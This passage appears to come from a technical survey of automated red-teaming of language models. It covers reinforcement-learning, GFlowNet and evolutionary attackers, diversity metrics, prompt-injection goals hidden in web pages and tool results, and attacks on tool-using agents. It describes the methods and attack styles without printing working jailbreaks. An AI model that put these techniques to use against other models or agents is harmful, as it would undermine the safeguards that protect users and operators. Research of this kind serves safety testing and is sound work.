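Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. The reward was −log(1 − r), which is 0.7 when the judge is 50% sure that a reply is offensive, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. This favours attacks that leave the judge in no doubt. Output without a question mark earned −3. A KL penalty with weight α held the attacker close to the supervised model, and the reward term had weight 1 − α. Perez and colleagues tried three values of α, with these results for the 280-billion-parameter attacker:

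| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (higher = more repetitive) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

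With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning beat supervised training by about five points and lost almost no variety. A slightly weaker penalty doubled the success rate, but the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 60.5% to 33.3%. We would expect roughly this sharp a change when β is inside an exponential. At α = 0.30, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to generate questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and the chatbot tended to accept the premise. The 42.3% success rate therefore mostly reflects a single serious weakness.

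The starting model sometimes wrote this attack before any reinforcement learning. When Perez and colleagues clustered the successful zero-shot questions, one cluster already included questions about becoming invisible or acting without consequences. Training made this attack the attacker's main output, much as we would expect from p*.

Methods that need less compute compare surprisingly well. A 7-billion-parameter attacker using few-shot prompting at a temperature of 0.001 drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, about the same as reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty. Its questions were also much more varied, with a Self-BLEU score of 33.7 and 79.1% distinct three-word sequences. However, the judge rated 36% of them as offensive in themselves, compared with 13.5% for the reinforcement-learning attacker, and an offensive reply is a less interesting discovery when the question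 was offensive too.

Perez and colleagues also used the prompted methods to look for other failures, and often needed only a new instruction or a new judge. A program checked the replies to the half million zero-shot questions for leaked training data and found 1,709 that contained a run of 13 words from that data. Another 100,000 questions asked for a phone number, and 3,206 of the replies contained one, including real helplines cited in the wrong context. The attacker also wrote names of social groups and question templates to insert them into, and the replies to these questions were more often offensive about some groups than others. In longer conversations with an adversarial attacker, the chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive over time.

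### How to measure variety

Researchers usually measure variety in one of four ways, and an attacker can look varied on one measure and repetitive on another.

Self-BLEU measures how much an attacker repeats its own wording. It compares each attack with others from the same attacker using BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short word sequences two texts share. Perez and colleagues took each question's highest overlap with any of 1,000 others. A larger comparison set can raise the score because it offers more chances of a close match.

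The second measure compares meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the embedding vectors of two attacks point the same way. A lower average over all pairs of attacks means more variety. This measure can detect paraphrases that share no words, but it depends on what the embedding model treats as similar, so two attacks on the same topic may look alike even if they use different tricks.

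Counting harm categories measures how many kinds of harmful behaviour the attacker reaches. Yun and colleagues used a safety classifier to assign attacks to categories such as privacy, hate and violent crime. By that measure, their home-address attacker reached one category, however many wordings it produced. But a single role-play trick could reach every category, so a high count doesn't show that an attacker has several methods.

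Counting strategies addresses that gap. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o assign each attack to one of 35 tactics from WildTeaming. If qᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i, the entropy is

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

and 2^H is the effective number of strategies. Four equally common tactics give H = 2 and an effective number of 4. If one of the four accounts for nearly everything, the number falls towards 1. An attacker trained alone had an entropy of 0.90, or about 1.9 effective strategies, compared with 2.20 and 4.6 for one trained together with its target. A fixed list has an obvious weakness, though, since it forces any new tactic into an old category.

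Huang and colleagues define strategies by how outputs respond to training, so they don't need a fixed list. Two outputs belong to the same strategy if a training step that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond similarly to training on other outputs. On mathematics problems, the resulting groups matched solution methods that people would recognise. The same test could perhaps identify attack strategies, although it requires access to the attacker's weights.

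A small invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Take these two sets of harmless questions:

| Set | Questions | Word pairs shared with another question | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "What would you do if you were invisible?" "Nobody can see you today. Any plans?" "Describe an afternoon spent completely unseen." | 0% | 1 |
| Templated | "What would you do if you were invisible?" "What would you do if you were rich?" "What would you do if you were king?" | 86% | 3 |

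The reworded set would score as more varied than the templated set on a measure of wording such as Self-BLEU, but as less varied on a count of subjects. A count of strategies might give 1 for both sets, since every question asks the target to imagine a situation.

The measures also disagree in real experiments. When Hong and colleagues added a bonus for randomness to the attacker's reward, variety measured by embeddings rose slightly, but Self-BLEU didn't change. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, all the measures ranked the 280-billion-parameter attackers in the same order, but they were all based on words and word sequences, so their agreement is little evidence of how much the attackers' methods varied. For this reason, *CoFiBreak* (2026), a system for training attackers that work over several turns, treats the choice of strategy and the wording of the conversation as separate targets.

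Measures of variety also depend on which attacks are counted. An attacker that produces one working trick and a thousand varied failures will score well on variety if the failures are included. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) therefore reports the average cosine similarity of successful attacks only. Hong and colleagues measure variety only among attacks whose replies pass a toxicity threshold, and repeat the calculation at several thresholds. In one of their tests, plain reinforcement learning scored well on variety, but few of its attacks passed more than the lowest thresholds.

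## Rewards and sampling methods that keep attacks varied

Plain reinforcement learning rewards an attacker as much for the thousandth copy of a working attack as for the first. Researchers have tried to change this without changing the target model, by rewarding the attacker for novelty, training it to sample each attack in proportion to how well it works, or giving it a different goal each time.

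### A reward for novelty

Hong and colleagues add three terms to the judge's score and the KL penalty. The total reward for an attack x is

r(x) − β log(p(x) / p_ref(x)) − λ_E log p(x) + λ₁N₁(x) + λ₂N₂(x)

The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. N₁ is the attack's negative Self-BLEU score, which rewards new wording. N₂ is its negative cosine similarity to other attacks, which rewards new meaning. Both compare the attack with everything the attacker has written since training began, so a trick earns less reward each time the attacker repeats it.

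Suppose the reward is the judge's score minus the attack's similarity to earlier attacks, with the similarity given a weight of 1. Role-play has a score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8, so it earns 0.1. False claims of authority have a score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2, so they earn 0.4, and training favours them until they also become similar to earlier attacks. At a weight of 3, role-play earns −1.5 and false authority earns 0, so both lose to a completely new attack that nearly always fails and scores only 0.05. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments (1 for each novelty term and 0.01 for entropy), but they warn that the right weights may depend on the model and the task.

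The entropy bonus did little on its own, and the formula for the optimum suggests why. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows, a KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus:

−KL(p ‖ p_ref) = H(p) + E[log p_ref(x)]

Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001, so entropy has a total weight of 0.011. Without the novelty terms, the optimum would be proportional to p_ref(x)^(1/11) · exp(r(x)/0.011). If the starting model is equally likely to write two attacks, a difference of 0.1 in score makes the higher-scoring one about 8,900 times as likely as the other. Without the entropy bonus the factor is 10⁴³, but even with it the weaker attack almost disappears. The small exponent on p_ref also means that the starting model does little to keep the text readable, though Hong and colleagues added a separate penalty for gibberish in the tests where the attacker had to write instructions.

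GPT-2 was the attacker in every test. In one, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, which the target then continued. In the others, it wrote instructions for two chatbots, one of them the 7-billion-parameter Dolly. Novelty rewards made the attacks more varied in every test. Attackers trained with these rewards matched plain reinforcement learning's success rate on the reviews and beat it on the instructions, perhaps because instructions that succeed are harder to find and a wider search helps. A reward for variety in the target's replies worked less well, because the attacker could keep asking nearly the same question as long as the answers differed.

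The method found 196 successful attacks against Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained heavily to avoid toxic output. The classifier seems to have mislabeled several of these. A run in this set-up produced about 40,000 attacks, so roughly one in 200 succeeded.

Hong and colleagues measured success and variety over all the attacks written during training. An attacker that moved from one trick to the next would look varied by this measure, even if its attacks at any given point were repetitive. The full set of attacks from training may therefore be more useful than the finished attacker.

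### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained attackers this way. Their reward is

R(x) = p_ref(x)^(1/γ) · exp(s(x)/β)

Here s(x) is the logarithm of the judge's probability that the reply is harmful, averaged over several replies. For each attack, training minimises the loss

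(log p(x) + log Z − log R(x))²

Z is a single number, trained along with the attacker's weights, that estimates the sum of R over all possible texts. The loss is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z. If the attacker generates x less often than that, the expression in brackets is negative and training makes x more likely.

Lee and colleagues set γ to 1 and β to 0.1. With γ = 1, R(x)/Z is the same formula as p*, the optimum under a KL penalty, with s(x) in place of r(x). A perfectly trained GFlowNet would therefore write each attack with the same probability as an attacker trained perfectly on the same score with a KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the exponential raises the judge's probability to the tenth power, so an attack that consistently gets 0.9 is about 357 times as likely as one that consistently gets 0.5, if the starting model is equally likely to write both.

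Standard reinforcement learning trains the attacker only on attacks it has just written, whereas the squared loss works for any text, regardless of who wrote it or when. About half of Lee and colleagues' training examples came from a replay buffer, a store of earlier attacks and their scores, so the attacker could train on one lucky discovery many times. The rest came from the attacker itself, some of them sampled at altered temperatures to make its output more or less random. Because the loss doesn't require newly written attacks, *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) separates generating attacks from training, so that both can run at once.

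Replay was not enough against targets with safety training. The GFlowNet attacker succeeded in only 11.6% of its attacks on Gemma-2B, a small Google chatbot. Lee and colleagues then added a second stage, in which they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting attacker to imitate attacks found during training. They used only attacks that the judge scored above 0.7 and that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This raised the success rate to 85.2%. In a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, the second stage took about two hours, after nearly 42 for the first.

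The second stage weights every stored attack equally. This discards the score differences that the exponential had magnified, so the final attacker is no longer trained toward p*. The table gives success rates per attack for attackers trained against Gemma-2B, on that target and three others.

| Attacker | Gemma-2B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
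| Novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

Plain reinforcement learning settled on almost a single attack, which worked on Mistral but on none of the nine other models that Lee and colleagues tried. The novelty reward scored zero in their tests, but this is hard to compare directly with Hong and colleagues' better results, because the two groups used different judges and Lee and colleagues tested the finished attacker.

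The gain from replay comes from reusing successful attacks, so the first stage has to find some. When Lee and colleagues tried to build the imitation set for Llama-2-7B-chat from the novelty-reward attacker's output, they found no attack good enough to keep, whereas the GFlowNet supplied 9,021.

The more varied attacks were also more useful for safety training. Lee and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2B to refuse the attacks from each method. The copy trained on plain reinforcement learning's attacks still failed on 81% of the two-stage attacker's attacks, compared with 3.8% for the copy trained on the two-stage attacker's output. Neither copy faced an attacker that had adapted to it.

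Much of this variety seems to be in subject matter. Several of the successful attacks on Gemma that Lee and colleagues print are bare requests that open with "Research" or "Outline" and differ mainly in the harmful task. They first trained the attacker on 3,003 harmful prompts from two public datasets, which may well explain the format.

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026), a replication at the Turkish telecoms company Turkcell, also found a modest gain in variety. The team used newer small models and attacked in English and Turkish. In one comparison, the two GFlowNet stages raised success from 8% to 79%, while the average similarity between attacks fell only from 0.62 to 0.54. They acknowledge that the attacks remain very similar, but argue that their toxicity makes up for it. That is hard to accept if the aim is to find many weaknesses. In their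 tests, the Turkish attacks were more alike than the English ones and lost much more of their success when used against a larger version of the target.

### Changing the distribution itself

A better training method can't help much if the distribution it aims at is already narrow. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, changed both the training and the reward. They argue that Z is very hard to estimate over so many possible texts, and that a poor estimate destabilises training and can cause mode collapse. Their loss compares two attacks instead:

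[log(p(x₁) / p(x₂)) − log(R(x₁) / R(x₂))]²

The normalizing constant Z cancels, and the ideal distribution for any given reward R stays the same. Because the target's replies and the judge's scores vary between attempts, Kwon and colleagues also ignore pairs of attacks whose rewards are nearly equal.

The change to the reward concerns gibberish. The judge often gives meaningless text a score of 0.2 or 0.3, and when this score was the whole reward, training converged on gibberish and found no successful attacks. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sentences, so sampling in proportion to such scores would produce gibberish nearly all the time. Multiplying the reward by p_ref prevents this but ties the attacker to texts that the starting model already favours.

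Kwon and colleagues replaced that factor with a cutoff. They set the reward to zero if the starting model assigns too low a probability to an attack's least likely tokens. Above the cutoff, the reward depends only on the judge's score. The table shows the number of distinct successful attacks among 1,024, counting attacks with similar embeddings as one.

| Reward | Loss with Z | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
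| Judge's score only | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's score × p_ref | 14 | 20 |
| Judge's score, cutoff on the whole text's probability | 65 | 78 |
| Judge's score, cutoff on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Removing p_ref increased the count more than removing Z did. With the original loss, the new cutoff raised the count from 14 to 67, while the pairwise loss alone raised it from 14 to 20. Much of the narrowness therefore came from the distribution the GFlowNet was trained to match, which fits the earlier point that mode collapse can be optimal under a KL penalty.

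Sinha and colleagues also change the distribution instead of relying on a KL penalty to limit mode collapse. They divide each reward by the output's probability, so rare successes count for more and each output's final probability is proportional to its reward. If the three kinds of attack in the earlier example were the only possible outputs, role-play would make up 58%, false authority 39% and blunt requests 3%, for a success rate of 76%. With real text, the model would produce gibberish again unless something else kept the attacks readable.

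In Kwon and colleagues' main comparison, their full method found 134 distinct attacks with a 93% success rate, compared with about 18 at 94% for Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet loss and 3 at 92% for plain reinforcement learning. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker trained by another group, succeeded only 7% of the time but found 75 distinct attacks, so almost every success was different. A developer looking for weaknesses might still prefer it to the GFlowNet, because failed attempts use up only queries.

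The attacker and target were both small models based on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The advantage also shrank on unfamiliar targets. When Kwon and colleagues tried the same attackers on gpt-oss-20B, their method found 90 distinct attacks, while an attacker only prompted with examples found 78.

### Separate goals and repeated attempts

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) split attack generation into two steps in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first produces a long list of goals, either by extending a few examples or by rewriting attacks from an existing dataset. A single attacker model then learns to write attacks for whichever goal it receives.

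Each goal has its own grader, a yes/no question that a language model answers about the target's reply. If the goal is to make the target recommend daily exercise, the question is whether the reply urges daily exercise, and the score is the probability of "yes". Such graders are particularly useful for indirect prompt injection, where a general judge cannot work because a link in a reply may be what one user asked for but a sign of a successful attack on another.

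The attacker also receives a crude example attack for its goal. On its first attempt, it earns more for staying close to the example. The examples differ from goal to goal, so this reward discourages the attacker from using the same text everywhere. It then makes further attempts at the same goal, five in all during training, and learns after each one whether it worked. From the second attempt on, the reward includes

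R_div = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier attempt at this goal)

All the attempts in a sequence share a goal, which would make their ordinary embeddings similar whatever the tactics, so Beutel and colleagues remove the goal component. They take the embeddings of the example attacks for all the goals in a training batch, and find the subspace that those vectors span. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, and e(x) is the embedding of an attack, what remains is

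style(x) = e(x) − QQᵀe(x)

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with goals varying along the first and tactics along the second. Two attacks on the same goal with the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, which drops to −1 after the first coordinate is removed. Real embeddings don't separate goals from tactics so neatly. The example attacks have a style of their own, so the subtraction probably removes some of the style along with the goal.

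The total reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_div × R_length

Multiplying the scores in a reward makes it hard for the attacker to neglect one aim in favour of another. An attack with a success score of 0.9 and a diversity score of 0.1 gets 0.09, while one with 0.5 for both gets 0.25, although a sum would rate them equally. The drawback is that a factor near zero makes the reward close to zero whatever the other factors are, so Beutel and colleagues keep their length factor between 0.5 and 1. They needed that factor because the attacker could easily raise its diversity score by padding its attacks with arbitrary text.

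### What the OpenAI experiments found

For the jailbreak test, Beutel and colleagues used an attacker the size of GPT-3.5 with no safety training against GPT-4 Turbo. They gave it 654 goals not seen in training and allowed ten attempts at each. An attempt counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation classifier gave the reply a score above 0.5. Both diversity columns in the table use cosine similarity, and higher numbers mean more variety. The last column shows the success rate according to the goals' own graders.

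| Method | Success | Diversity | Style diversity | Success by goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 | not reported |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Novelty reward | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Goals and examples, single-step training | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Multi-step training | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Multi-step training, goal component removed | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

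Multi-step training had a success rate ten points lower than plain reinforcement learning but produced far more varied attacks. Removing the goal component increased style diversity further, as intended.

The novelty reward's result is uncertain. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 0.42 over three training runs, so some runs must have gone much better than others. Beutel and colleagues also compared new attacks only with the last ten batches, while Hong and colleagues used the whole history. With the shorter history, an attacker can reuse an old trick once it has dropped out of the comparison. When Beutel and colleagues read the attacks, they found them "fairly uniform to the human eye", despite the seemingly high diversity score.

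The last column shows a more serious problem for the method, which is that the multi-step attacker achieved its assigned goal in only 3% of attempts. Most of its 86% success therefore came from replies that the classifier flagged for other reasons. The reward design helps explain this. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the main rewards together, but within R_success they averaged the classifier's score with the grader's, so an attacker could ignore the goal and still earn up to half of the success reward. In single runs that varied one component at a time, the reward for staying near the example added most of the variety, and the graders added little.

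Their prompt injection test avoids this problem because it measured success only with the goal's grader. The goals were harmless, such as making the target include a link or answer an irrelevant question. The attacker trained on 4,664 cases with instructions hidden in web pages, then was tested on 1,102 new cases with instructions hidden in the results of software functions. It succeeded in 32% of attempts after single-step training and 42% after multi-step training, compared with 2% for one-shot prompting.

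Overall diversity was between 0.20 and 0.23 for every method, but that figure partly reflects the variety of the goals. Style diversity, which is more informative, fell from 0.78 for one-shot prompting to 0.50 for multi-step training. Removing the goal component raised it to 0.62, with a success rate of 35%. In the printed examples, the single-step attacker submits the same text on its first and tenth attempts, while the multi-step attackers at least reword theirs.

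### A general-purpose attacker

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes an attacker that also starts from a list of goals. For each goal, a large language model writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric of yes/no questions. Combinations of these produced 36,220 training instructions for Qwen3-8B, an open model that had been through safety training. The attacker learned from a judge that applied the rubrics, and had no access to the specialised detectors NVIDIA used for the final test.

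The attacker that did best on the validation set succeeded in 85% of attacks on the kinds of goal it had trained on, compared with 34% for the original Qwen3-8B. On new kinds of goal, training raised its success rate only from 21% to 29%, though another trained version reached 38%.

Training did not increase variety, and the original model's successful attacks were slightly more varied on average than those of the best trained attackers. The varied instructions may well have limited the loss of variety, since the attackers tended to use the examples and disguises they were given. In preliminary tests with one goal and one fixed detector, the attacks were simpler and more often exploited the detector.

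NVIDIA's team then added a diversity term, which rewarded attacks for differing from a fixed set that the untrained model had written. With Qwen3-8B as both target and judge, the term slightly lowered success on familiar goals, but raised success on new ones and made the attacks more varied than the untrained model's. With Gemma-3-12B in both roles, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. The team suspects that better settings could fix this but lacked the computing power to check.

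The fixed comparison set is probably a weakness. An attacker can satisfy the diversity term by moving to one new kind of attack and repeating it, because the set never grows to include its latest output. Hong and colleagues prevent this by comparing against a growing history of attacks, but the reward then keeps changing during training.

### Where the variety comes from

The judge scores each attack on its own, so each of these methods adds information about other attacks to training, in the form of a history of earlier attempts, a store of successes or a range of goals. The results favour storing successes and varying goals over using a novelty reward alone, which did poorly in all three later comparisons, although none of them reproduced Hong and colleagues' set-up exactly.

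However, stored attacks and goals depend heavily on what researchers initially supply. Lee and colleagues began with thousands of harmful prompts, Beutel and colleagues took their jailbreak goals from human attacks, and NVIDIA's attacker received suggested disguises. Training made this material much more effective, but there is less evidence that it widened the range of tactics.

When the target is fixed, the attacker also keeps earning rewards for exploiting weaknesses it already knows. Yun and colleagues compared methods on several fixed targets and found that the attackers struggled to reach different categories of harm, so their own method changes the target during training. None of the rewards described here requires an attacker to cover any particular category. Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak test shows that even an attacker with an assigned goal may learn to ignore that goal.

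## Evolutionary search over prompts

A developer who wants attacks of every kind can use quality-diversity search, a form of evolutionary search that keeps the best attack found for each kind.

Evolutionary search on text keeps a population of prompts and gives each a fitness score. A language model creates a new prompt by rewriting one parent picked from the population (mutation) or combining several (crossover). The target answers the new prompt, a judge scores the reply, and the score determines whether the prompt joins the population. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) studies a system in which fitness is a moderation classifier's score for the reply, reduced by 15% if the reply looks like a refusal.

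Two systems from 2023 applied evolutionary search to jailbreaks. GPTFuzzer mutates a set of seed prompts. AutoDAN (not the later AutoDAN-Turbo) refines hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm and a language model, and needs white-box access. Neither reserves places in its population for different kinds of attack. Selection on a single score tends to fill a population with descendants of a few early successes, which is much the same problem as mode collapse in a trained attacker.

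### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to use quality-diversity search against language models. They adapted MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm that divides possible solutions into the cells of a grid, called the archive, and keeps the best solution found for each cell. Their grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role-play, misspellings or false claims of authority. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. After filling some cells with generated prompts, the search repeats these steps:

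1. **Choose a parent and a destination.** The parent is a random prompt from the archive. The destination is a cell, and the search favours cells whose current prompts have low fitness.
2. **Mutate.** Llama 2 70B rewrites the parent to fit the destination's risk category, then rewrites the result to fit its attack style.
3. **Filter.** The search discards the child if its BLEU overlap with the parent is 0.6 or more, which removes about 24% of children.
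4. **Compare.** The target answers the child. If the destination is empty, the child goes in. Otherwise a judge, also Llama 2 70B, reads the replies to the child and to the cell's occupant and decides which is more harmful. The winner keeps the cell.

The search strongly favors cells with low fitness. The description implies that it chooses cell z as the destination with probability proportional to exp(−F(z)/t), where F(z) is the cell's fitness, and Samvelyan and colleagues set t to 0.1. A cell with a fitness of 0.1 is then about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with a fitness of 0.9, so the search rarely targets cells whose attacks already work.

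### A three-by-three example

Suppose the grid has only three risk categories and three attack styles, and the judge scores each attack from 0 to 1. The search starts with a role-play about fraud that scores 0.6.

1. The search sends the fraud role-play to the cell for privacy and false authority. The child scores only 0.1, but the cell is empty, so it goes in.
2. The fraud role-play is again the parent, this time for insults and role-play. The child scores 0.5 and fills another empty cell.
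3. The weak privacy attack becomes the parent for fraud and false authority. The child keeps the claim of authority, which works better for this request, and scores 0.8.
4. The new fraud attack becomes the parent for privacy and false authority. The child scores 0.7 and replaces the attack that scored 0.1.

| | Role-play | False authority | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.6 | 0.8 | empty |
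| Privacy | empty | 0.7 (was 0.1) | empty |
| Insults | 0.5 | empty | empty |

At the first step, a search that kept only its best attack would have kept the one scoring 0.6 and discarded the one scoring 0.1, from which the eventual winner descended. It might still have reached 0.8 by turning the fraud role-play directly into a claim of authority, so the example shows only that keeping a weaker attack can help.

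There is some evidence that detours help. Samvelyan and colleagues found that their full method beat both a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that mutated prompts only within their own cells. They also used the method to find trivia questions that a small model gets wrong and a larger one gets right. A question that failed this test could still enter an empty cell, with a fitness of 0.1, to serve as a parent. The search filled 97% of cells and reached a mean fitness of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 when it wrote each question from scratch.

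### Results and ablations

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the archive successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger versions of Llama 2 resisted the attacks no better, with success rates of at least 90%. These rates are the share of archive cells that held a successful prompt, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Each round produced at least 16 prompts, so even after filtering, the search queried the target more than 200 times per cell.

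The grid alone did not guarantee variety. Without the filter for near-copies, success rose to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused effective prompts in many cells. One prompt can fit several cells because the categories overlap.

Another ablation replaced the pairwise judge with a classifier's score for deciding which prompt kept a cell. Success rose when measured by that classifier but fell when measured by GPT-4, and the archive almost stopped changing once the scores reached their maximum.

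On average, the attack prompts kept about half their success rate on a new target, with four replies allowed per prompt. Archives built against Llama 3 had a 66% success rate against GPT-4o, while those built against Mistral had only a 1% success rate against Llama 2. Attacks found on a better-defended target generally transferred better.

Samvelyan and colleagues also compared their method, Rainbow Teaming, with PAIR on 100 specific harmful behaviours, using the same model to write the attacks. According to the classifier Llama Guard, Rainbow Teaming elicited 41 of the behaviours and PAIR 11. According to the benchmark's own classifier, the counts were 7 and 1. Rainbow Teaming did better on both, but its absolute success rate is very uncertain because the two classifiers gave such different counts.

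### Fine-tuning on the archive

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether the archive could help defend a model. They built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B and fine-tuned the model on safe replies to the prompts in 12 of them. The attack success rate on the other three archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, as judged by GPT-4. The model's scores on two general benchmarks fell by less than a percentage point.

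A new run of Rainbow Teaming against the fine-tuned model was a harder test, and it succeeded in 39% of cells, compared with a 0.3% success rate on the fixed test set. The model had evidently learned to resist more than the exact prompts it trained on, but the gap between the two results shows how much a fixed test set can overstate a model's resistance.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that the method helped evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models.

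### Memory and specialised attackers

*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises Rainbow Teaming for storing only one prompt per cell, which loses any second attack of the same kind. *Ruby Teaming* (2024) adds memory as a third dimension of the archive, so later mutations can use earlier versions of a prompt.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use the grid to train attackers. They divide 11 attack styles among four copies of GPT-2, and each copy learns to write attacks in its own styles for all 14 risk categories. For a requested category c and style s, the reward for attack x is

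r(c, s, x) = E[P(c | x, y) · P(s | x) · r(x, y)]

Here r(x, y) is the judge's score for the target's reply y. The other two factors are classifiers' estimates of the probability that the reply belongs to category c and that the attack belongs to style s. If a reply scores 0.9 for harm, but the classifiers give the requested category a probability of 0.1 and the requested style 0.8, the reward is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072. An attack that ignores its assigned category therefore gets a much lower reward than it would under Beutel and colleagues' averaged reward.

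The attackers train with GFlowNet. The system stores past attacks separately for each of the 154 cells. Every 400 steps, it reassigns styles so that each attacker tends to get the ones it already produces most.

In the table, the QD-Score adds up the harm score of the best attack in each cell, so its maximum is 154. Coverage is the share of cells that contain any attack, however weak.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: QD-Score | Coverage | Gemma-2-9B: QD-Score | Coverage |
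|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 | 40% | 53.2 | 66% |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 | 58% | 74.8 | 82% |
| GFlowNet | 80.2 | 74% | 77.0 | 75% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 | 96% | 93.9 | 98% |

Ruby Teaming's memory seems to help on both targets. The comparison with trained attackers is less fair because Rainbow and Ruby Teaming started from raw prompts, while the trained attackers started from data that PAIR had already improved.

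Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming has a higher QD-Score than the plain GFlowNet almost entirely because it fills more cells. On Llama, the average score per filled cell is about 0.69 for Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming and 0.70 for the GFlowNet. The gain in coverage is real, but Wang and colleagues trained their attackers on the same grid they used for scoring, while the GFlowNet was given no information about it. Their method still ranked first when an independent model relabelled the attack styles, so the result doesn't depend on one style classifier. It could still depend on the list of styles, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that another list could change the scores.

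### Evolving attacks on agents

The strongest recent successor is *T-MAP* (2026), which attacks agents that use tools such as email, a web browser or a file system. A prompt that the agent doesn't refuse can still fail because the agent calls a tool incorrectly or stops halfway. T-MAP's judge therefore distinguishes refusals, errors, partial successes and attacks that the agent carries out in full.

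T-MAP uses an eight-by-eight grid of risk categories and attack styles, but gives the mutating model more information than Rainbow Teaming does. An analyst model reads the complete record of what the agent did and explains why the parent prompt succeeded and why the prompt currently in the destination cell failed. The system also keeps a graph of tool calls that records how often each step from one tool to the next has worked and why. If searching an inbox and then sending a message usually succeeds, later attacks can use that sequence.

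The main target was GPT-5-mini in five sandboxed environments, with a limit of 300 attack prompts in each. The table gives averages over the prompts in the final archives.

| Method | Refused | Carried out in full | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell, no search | 87.8% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Refinement within each cell | 50.3% | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Evolution in the style of Rainbow Teaming | 23.1% | 32.5% | 12.8 |
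| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% | 21.8 |

Ordinary evolution already overcame most refusals, so much of T-MAP's advantage comes from getting the agent to complete the task. Removing the tool graph lowered full successes by about 13 percentage points and nearly doubled errors. T-MAP also beat ordinary evolution on every other target tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, although the Claude models refused relatively often. Real deployments usually have permission checks that the sandboxes lacked, so these rates may not carry over.

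Evolution can also work on images or, as in *AgenticRed* (2026), on whole programs that carry out attacks.

### Can a full grid miss a category?

The main objection to all these grids is that people choose the categories. Samvelyan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method, and Zhou and colleagues, in a comparison of methods, class Rainbow Teaming as adding no new attacks. For example, one of the stronger attacks found by Wallace and colleagues is a passage that imitates the target's private reasoning. If nobody had thought of this attack, mutation might still produce it by accident, but the archive would file it under an existing style such as role-play, and even a full grid would not show that a category was missing.

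Familiar categories may also be the least useful to test. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming in practice, found that defence teams often strengthen a system in advance against the risks on a known list, which makes attacks from that list less productive.

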